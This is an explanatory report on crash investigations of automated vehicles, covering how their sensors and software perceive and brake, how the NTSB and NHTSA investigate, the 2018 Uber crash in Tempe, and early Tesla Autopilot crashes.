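# Crash investigations of automated vehicles: perception failures and the division of blame

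## How automated vehicles perceive the road, and who investigates their crashes

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Many private cars can now keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead while a driver watches, and driverless taxis carry passengers in Austin, Atlanta and other American cities. Some of their crashes look baffling from outside, as when a car runs at full speed into a stationary vehicle that has been in plain view for several seconds, and neither the software nor the driver brakes. Public investigators then try to establish what the sensors detected, how the software classified the object, and what the person in charge expected the system to handle. Drivers, manufacturers, taxi operators and regulators may each have contributed to the crash, and investigating bodies do not all divide the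 responsibility in the same way.

### Levels of automation

Engineers classify these systems using a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has adopted it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, defines each level by what the human still has to do.

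| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together, in some circumstances | Stays fully engaged throughout |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in some circumstances | Takes back control when the system asks |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task within set limits | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
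| 5 | Does the whole driving task everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

A system at Level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system (ADS). Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Whether a system counts as an ADS depends on what it is meant to do, regardless of how well it drives. A prototype is therefore an ADS if the finished product is meant to be one, even with a safety operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA found that companies had labelled some Level 2 systems as ADS in crash reports, and some ADS as Level 2.

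Level 2, or partial automation, matters most for private cars. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two crashes of Ford cars, cites a study of manufacturers that account for 80% of the American passenger fleet. Of their 2023 models, 54% had lane centring.

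The driver stays responsible at Level 2 because the SAE standard describes such a system as able to detect and respond to only some events, and the driver has to handle the rest. This is true even of hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers on mapped highways but is still Level 2. A Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, whereas a Level 2 system may give no prompt, so the driver has to notice when the car is failing to react to something.

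Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. Studies have found that AEB reduces crashes. The evidence that adding Level 2 automation reduces them further is weaker. The NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety comparison of cars from two manufacturers, in which vehicles with partial automation crashed no less often than similar vehicles with only crash-avoidance features.

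### From sensor signal to brake

An automated vehicle goes through a chain of steps to brake for a stopped car, and a failure at any step can look the same from the roadside. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually full public account of one such chain, in an Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The vehicle carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar.

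Cameras provide the detail software needs to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, read a speed-limit sign and check the colour of a traffic light. But the range at which a camera can detect an object depends on the object's size and visibility, and cameras work less well in the dark. Ford warns in its manual that its collision-avoidance systems have limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night.

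Radar sends out radio waves and times their return. It works in the dark, and its main advantage is that it measures the speed of moving objects. It handles stationary objects poorly because an overpass or a bridge abutment also reflects radio waves and can be mistaken for a stopped car. Lidar works similarly but uses laser pulses, and it produces a much more detailed three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, by day or night. However, it cannot tell a red light from a green one, and rain and fog scatter its beam. The Fords in the 2026 report had cameras and radar but no lidar.

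The range of a vehicle's sensors limits how much time it has to respond to an obstacle, including the time it needs to brake. The lidar on the Uber vehicle reached a little over 100 metres in every direction. Its radars reached 180 metres across a 20-degree field, or 65 metres across 90 degrees. A car travels 100 metres in five seconds at 45 mph and in three seconds at 75 mph.

Software next combines the sensors' signals into a single estimate of what is there, a step engineers call sensor fusion. Detection establishes only that something is present. Classification assigns it a type, which in Uber's system was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. Tracking links successive detections of the object into a history of its positions. Path prediction then uses that history and a goal typical of the object's type to estimate where it will go. For example, Uber's software generally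 assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

A wrong or unstable label therefore causes errors in later processing. When Uber's software changed an object's type, it stopped using the tracking history to predict the object's path. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but while it kept the label "pedestrian", it could use measured speeds to predict that the person would cross.

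In a hypothetical case, a person three metres from the car's lane walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Software that uses the person's earlier positions can predict that they will reach the lane in about two seconds. If it uses only the latest position, it treats the person as a motionless object beside the car's path, which would not require the car to slow down.

The last steps are planning and braking. If an object's predicted path crosses the car's, the planner changes speed or steering, usually gently. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. The engineers wanted to reduce reactions to hazards that were not there and give the human operator time to take over.

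Some newer designs combine these steps. In an "end-to-end" system, a trained network does most of the processing that turns sensor signals into steering and braking, so investigators may have no separate label or track to read afterwards. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects such systems to struggle with rare situations with their own rules. His example is a stop sign on the side of a school bus, which means something different from one on a post.

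### Why a car may detect an obstacle and not brake

An automated vehicle has reason to hold back the brakes when its radar detects a stationary object, because many such objects are harmless. A stopped car and a steel sign gantry both approach a moving radar at the vehicle's own speed, so speed cannot distinguish them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one of 10,000 stationary radar returns is a stopped car and the other 9,999 are signs, bridges and similar objects. A filter that correctly dismisses 99.9% of the harmless returns still mistakes about ten of them for hazards. Even if the filter never misses the real car, the vehicle brakes about eleven times, and only one of those is justified. Reducing this to one false alarm for each real hazard would require a filter that correctly dismisses about 99.99% of the harmless returns.

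False braking is dangerous, especially on a fast road with traffic close behind. Requiring more certainty before braking makes it rarer, but the system then misses some real hazards. Another option is to require two sensors to agree. If a camera also classifies 99.9% of the harmless objects correctly, and its errors are independent of the radar's, false brakings in the example fall from ten per batch of returns to about one per hundred batches. But both sensors must now detect the real car. If each does so 90% of the time, again independently, both do so only 81% of the time, and the share of missed cars rises from 10% to 19%. That share would be higher at night, when the camera is weakest.

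Production cars contain compromises of this kind. Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. It cited false alarms and sudden braking in traffic as reasons, and added that the software is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range. Ford's AEB needs high confidence from radar and camera together, whereas a collision warning, which does less harm when it is wrong, can go off on radar alone if the object is moving.

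All of this is defensible engineering so long as an attentive person covers what the filter lets through.

### Complacency and overreliance

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. The NTSB's Tempe report defined automation complacency as a drop in performance that comes from a human operator's inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control and in air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It is milder in simple tasks. People also catch failures less reliably when failures are rare, so operators can become less effective at supervising a system as it becomes more reliable.

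Even without automation, people are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB describes laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could identify it from less than half a second of footage. When only 1% did, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. Watching clips in a laboratory is not the same as driving, but the difficulty is similar to the radar filter's because nearly everything that appears is harmless.

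Overreliance is a broader term than complacency. In the Ford report it means using an automated system without properly monitoring it, in situations for which it is not designed, or both. A driver who reads messages on a highway suited to the system is overreliant in the first sense. Both terms describe something a person did, but we can't determine who is to blame from them alone. Designers can also predict complacency, which is why many cars now have a driver monitoring system that infers attention from the force on the steering wheel or from a camera pointed at the face.

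### Who investigates, and what they can find out

The NTSB is an independent federal agency, founded in 1967 and best known for investigating air crashes. It also investigates selected road crashes. In each investigation it tries to find the probable cause and any contributing factors, and it recommends changes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes these investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, which do not serve to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The NTSB sends its recommendations to carmakers, agencies and others and grades their replies, but it is not a regulator and cannot make them comply. Koopman notes that NHTSA in particular has not responded satisfactorily to many of the recommendations. He says a final report usually takes 12 to 24 months.

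The NTSB's powers to gather evidence are much stronger. Under the same Code of Federal Regulations, its investigators have first access to wreckage and witnesses and decide alone how to test the evidence. They can subpoena medical records and personal electronic devices. They can also admit a company whose product was involved as a "party" that supplies technical staff, though the company's representatives may not be lawyers or speak for insurers. The NTSB form that parties sign forbids them to withhold any relevant information. The arrangement brings in people who know the software but work for a company with a stake in the outcome. Parties may propose a probable cause, but the board makes the finding.

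NHTSA, by contrast, investigates whether a vehicle or its software has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If so, the manufacturer must recall it. The agency can demand documents and answers, and it draws on owners' complaints and press reports. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes in which a Level 2 system or an ADS was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. Under the current version of this requirement, companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away, and many lesser collisions go into monthly reports. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

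NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, calls the reports an early-warning mechanism and keeps the order in its present form. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent rule. It still does not cover near misses, and companies can report only the crashes they hear about.

Two cases from autumn 2026 show the range of what NHTSA investigates. The agency opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the agency wanted to see the data behind Tesla's certificate, although no crash had prompted the inquiry. In November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency opened a recall query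 into 2,895 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. A recall in December 2025 was meant to stop them from passing school buses that were picking up or dropping off children.

Companies also investigate their own crashes. Uber ordered internal and external reviews after the Tempe crash. The company has the best access to the software, logs and staff, but it also decides what to ask and what to publish. If it is a party to an NTSB investigation, it must give the agency its findings.

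Outside investigators often depend on the manufacturer for access to crash data. Almost every new American car has an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed in the seconds before a crash. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20, but the rule still does not require recorders to store whether partial automation was on. Since 2022, European rules have required new models to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. In the two Ford crashes, the NTSB needed Ford's help to read the relevant modules, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without the data from those modules, neither the board nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was engaged.

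Courts decide guilt and damages. Prosecutors and plaintiffs can compel evidence too, but a plaintiff cannot simply give the jury the safety board's report. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars any part of it from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over the accident. Lawyers disagree about how broadly this applies. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* argues that courts may admit the factual portions at most, and never the probable cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a stricter ruling in a Washington State helicopter case, where the judge excluded the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although the other side had argued that the facts were admissible. The parties to a damages suit therefore have to use the vehicle's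 own data and their own experts to prove what the car detected. The statute's wording does not extend to criminal trials.

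## The Tempe report: a pedestrian detected but never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an ADS developed by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over when the software went wrong.

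The road was dry and had street lights, and the car was travelling at about the 45 mph speed limit. According to the NTSB, its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software tracked an object at her position from then on but never classified it as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or software faults during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. The system could report only the faults it was able to detect, but no other evidence points to a broken sensor.

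### The last six seconds

Investigators built a timeline from recorded data that Uber supplied. Under the party system, the group responsible for the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document behind the final report, consisted of one NTSB investigator, an Uber executive and a Volvo director. The first label below came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
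|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path | Radar estimates the object's speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | No history, no speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label unchanged, history in use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane | History lost at each change |
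| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the SUV's path | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | Label unchanged, history in use |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the SUV's path | Software plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Emergency; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
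| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The SUV slowed by a few miles per hour before and during the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of Herzberg.

### Why the labels mattered

Uber's software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. A plausible reason for this rule is that a sudden change of label can mean the software has mixed up two neighbouring objects, and the history of one would give a false path for the other. But the label on Herzberg and her bicycle kept changing, at one stage several times in little more than a second, and each time the software had to predict their path without any past positions.

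Until the last second and a half before impact, none of the software's predictions required the SUV to slow down. Just after a change of label, the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, beside the SUV's path. If the label lasted, it predicted a vehicle or a bicycle moving along the next lane in the same direction as the SUV. At 1.2 seconds, it registered an emergency because the supposed bicycle was by then in the SUV's lane, but it still did not predict that anyone was crossing the road.

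The lost history probably explains only part of the problem. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software could use the positions it was collecting. Herzberg was walking across the lane, and someone walking briskly covers about a metre and a half in that time, but the software still predicted a path straight up the left lane. The goal it assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed the sideways movement in its data.

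The software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary because an unknown object has no typical direction of travel, and it counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path. This default is reasonable for a traffic cone, but the software applied it to Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, as she entered the SUV's lane from the left. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

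The correct label might not have been enough either. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, so the software would not have assigned Herzberg the goal of crossing the road and would have had to predict her path from her measured speeds. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One passage of the NTSB's final report can be read that way, but the report's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere and only lacked the crossing goal for them. It remains unclear why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB observes only that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

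Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer in Bielefeld, commented on the case shortly before the final report came out, working from a press account. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Ladkin (2019) argued that a decent hazard identification process, in which engineers search a design for ways it could cause harm, would have flagged both the object categories and the discarded trajectories in advance. He also pointed out that the design ruled out the very simple safeguard of reacting to anything on a collision course, regardless of its type.

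Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators to expect them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during autonomous driving. Before the crash, the fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, and must have encountered many people crossing away from crosswalks. But a pedestrian usually waits for a gap, or a driver intervenes, so laps without a serious crash are weak evidence that the software could have handled these crossings alone.

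### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV could no longer steer round the object, and preventing a collision would have required braking beyond the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). The software therefore classed the situation as an emergency. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At that rate, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

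The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did. After that second, if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

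These rules worked badly together because an emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. After another second at nearly full speed, that braking would be even less adequate, unless the obstacle had moved or the software had found a way round it. For a real obstacle that stayed in the lane, the design therefore led almost inevitably to the gradual slowdown. In Tempe the alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, and the data do not show whether the slowdown had started before Vasquez took the wheel.

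According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of 2018, Uber told investigators that emergency braking was not enabled while the car was under computer control and that the company relied on the operator to act.

The logged speeds can be used to estimate how much difference earlier or harder braking would have made. The calculations here are the author's, not the NTSB's, and ignore any delay in the brakes themselves. At 44.8 mph, or 20.0 metres per second, a car that brakes at a constant 7 m/s² stops in 20.0² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres. With the jerk limit, it needs about 42 metres, 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at full strength.

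The SUV was about 48 metres from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds, 28 metres at 1.5 seconds and 22 metres at 1.2 seconds. If the software had predicted the crossing correctly at 2.5 seconds, the car could have stopped within Uber's own limits. At 1.2 seconds it could only have hit Herzberg more slowly:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
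| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |

The speed in the second row would be a few miles per hour lower if the gentle slowing for the turn counted towards the build-up of braking. An impact at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph, so the rule against braking to soften a crash may have mattered a great deal. Removing only the one-second delay, which gets most of the attention, would have achieved little, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak for most of the remaining time.

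Police tests found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph, and it had about 22 when the software identified the emergency. This was roughly the last instant when full braking could have prevented the collision. Most of the useful time had already passed while the software was changing the pedestrian's label.

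Ladkin saw sound technical reasons for some delay, because needless braking is dangerous. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a developmental system where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining this suppression with the rule against softening a crash, which left the operator as almost the only protection.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. She looked up again about one second before impact, around when the system began suppressing braking. She started to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. According to police, she looked up half a second before impact, rather than one second (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*).

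A cabin camera filmed the safety driver throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) identified it as a talent show. Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators reported events. But the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and the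 camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and putting it in the console. The phone was then out of the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the programme is circumstantial, though strong.

Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the footage from the forward-facing cameras suggests. In the footage, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look hard to avoid. Four days after the crash, the police had an officer in dark clothing stand with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely path while another drove the same SUV towards her. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet away, but this was an easy test because the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver presumably knew what to look for.

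The geometry of the road is better evidence of whether the driver could have stopped. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet from the crash site and Herzberg had just entered the left through lane. Nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who began braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. It seems to have subtracted the time a full stop takes from the time to impact. That is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. Using distances instead gives the driver about 2.6 seconds. Either is usually enough time for a driver who is watching the road to react. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and prosecutors later charged her.

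Vasquez had been trained for the job. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a three-week course for new operators, held in a classroom, on a closed track and on public roads. Uber taught operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. By the time of the crash, Vasquez had spent 152 hours in autonomous mode and had driven the route 73 times. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and ruled out inexperience as a factor. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, though she had also broken an explicit rule.

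### How Uber supervised its operators

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle, one behind the wheel and the other in the passenger seat, noting unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber removed the second person and had the driver note events with a tap or two on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more test vehicles. But the only person watching the road now sometimes had to look away from it, and nobody else in the car could spot a hazard or notice the driver using a phone. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

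The cabin camera could have partly replaced the second person, but Uber rarely looked at the footage. Managers said they made spot checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and the company kept no record of checks that found nothing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Under Uber's rules, physically using a phone while operating a test vehicle meant dismissal. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and gave the other nine remedial training. The company had good evidence that operators were using phones before it left Vasquez alone in the car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of her.

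The company made clear to operators that phones were not allowed in the left seat, with posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe and training in the first week. Common industry practice was to have operators sign the phone policy separately. The company did not do this, but Vasquez had signed a general agreement to follow its driving policies. Having someone watch the video would probably have helped more than extra paperwork.

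Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash, to object to how the programme was running. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He thought Uber should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles, and he blamed both the technology and the operators, some of whom appeared to lack proper training or vetting. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting the second person back in each vehicle. He also wanted the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018).

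Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the records that Uber gave the NTSB, which list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, mostly from behind. Miller may also have been counting damage during manual driving, or scrapes too small for Uber's records. His proposal about the second operator does not depend on the count, and Uber adopted it after the Tempe crash.

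The NTSB attributed these lapses to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation manages risk. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people and had a technical team for system safety, but it had no operational safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety. The NTSB found that a list of company values, including "We have a bias for action and accountability", served as guidance instead. Uber also had a drug-testing policy, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. Drugs do not seem to have played a part in the crash, but the NTSB cited the missed test as a sign of how Uber treated its own rules.

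Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a statement attached to the final report that Uber had become complacent, just as its operator had. In his account, Uber dropped the dedicated observer because testing was going well. This is a little speculative, since Uber said it did so because of the tablet and because it wanted to run more vehicles. But his account fits Uber's removal of a human check without strengthening the review of the video.

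### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems worked when a human was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from two systems.

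Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo had an interest in them, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The results also exceed the system's stated abilities. Volvo's pedestrian function was meant to work at up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed, and to reduce speed by at most 28 mph, which would not slow a car from 43 mph to below 10 mph.

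Independent tests support the weaker claim that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested a different Volvo with the same generation of technology, and that car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at up to 37 mph. The NTSB reached the same conclusion about the factory system, and also concluded that Uber had removed it without replacing all of its abilities.

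Ladkin was more sympathetic to Uber on this point. He saw good reasons for turning off one of two safety systems rather than running both at once, because they can interact dangerously and analysing every combination of their states can be a huge task. But he also thought Uber would have done better to use different radar frequencies. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority, which solved both problems within nine months.

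### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, and the Tempe site closed in May. After internal and external reviews, Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph.

By then Uber had changed each part of the software involved in the crash. The software now kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross. Uber removed the one-second suppression after shortening it in stages to test the effect. Uber also made the software brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

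Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to avoid her. The test is a useful check that the repairs worked on the case that prompted them. It is much weaker evidence that the software would respond correctly to other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers had known for months exactly which encounter it needed to pass.

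The company also reported that the new braking rules had not increased false alarms, but it had used them only at 25 mph or less. A car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop at 7 m/s², less than a third of what it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to decide whether to brake. An unnecessary stop is also less dangerous at the lower speed. It is less clear whether the same rules would have been tolerable at 45 mph on North Mill Avenue, and Uber had originally judged some delay necessary at higher speeds.

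Uber also made changes to address the supervision failures that contributed to the crash. Two operators, now called mission specialists, rode in every vehicle, and only the one in the passenger seat used the tablet. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and it sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited driving to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also set up a safety department separate from the development and testing teams, and employees could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the deficiencies. Uber estimated that it would need another four or five years to put in place a full safety management system, the formal kind that airlines use.

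Other companies did not have to do the same. Arizona had set up an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. A committee representative told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making testing much safer. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, a developer could still test there at 45 mph with a single operator and without submitting a safety plan to anyone.

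## Federal reports on Tesla crashes since 2016

Unlike Uber's operator, who was trained and paid to watch the road, Tesla owners learn the limits of their driver-assistance software from a manual, a salesperson or experience. The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Tesla drivers were using this software, and three of those drivers died. In two later crashes, both in Texas, investigators first had to find out whether a person or the software had been driving.

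The software in the first four cases was Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which Tesla calls Autosteer. The cars also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB).

### Two trailers across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph under a semitrailer that was turning left across a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida. The truck driver should have given way. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, killing the car's 40-year-old driver. The weather was clear, and the sun was high and behind the car.

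In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found no evidence in the car's data that the system had detected the truck at Williston, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Autopilot therefore maintained the car's speed, and neither the collision warning nor the AEB activated, although both were switched on. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software tracked the pedestrian but kept changing how it classified her.

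The Tesla's failure to brake for crossing traffic came from a known gap in its design, not a malfunction. Tesla had built its collision functions to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its automatic emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was meant to brake for crossing traffic. When the agency tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path.

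The Tesla driver had enough time to react. The road was straight, and a car coming over the crest before the junction was 1,132 feet from the point of impact, or 10.4 seconds away at 74 mph. The danger was visible for at most that long, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from 74 mph in about 130 metres, a distance the car covers in just under four seconds at that speed. This is a rough calculation, not the NTSB's. The board concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

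Investigators never learned what the Tesla driver was doing before the crash. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, and he neither braked nor steered after that. Investigators found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but the finding was inconclusive because his phone and one of his laptops were damaged.

The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". A limited-access road has entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic. The driver crashed on US-27A, which has junctions and private driveways. However, Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip he had also used Autopilot on a two-lane road with no central divider. Christopher Hart, a member of the National Transportation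 Safety Board, wrote in a concurring statement that US-27A is arguably a highway, which makes the warning ambiguous, and that very few owners read the manual. He thought the name "Autopilot" could lead the public to think they need not pay attention. A driver might also reasonably assume that a road is suitable if Autopilot switches on there.

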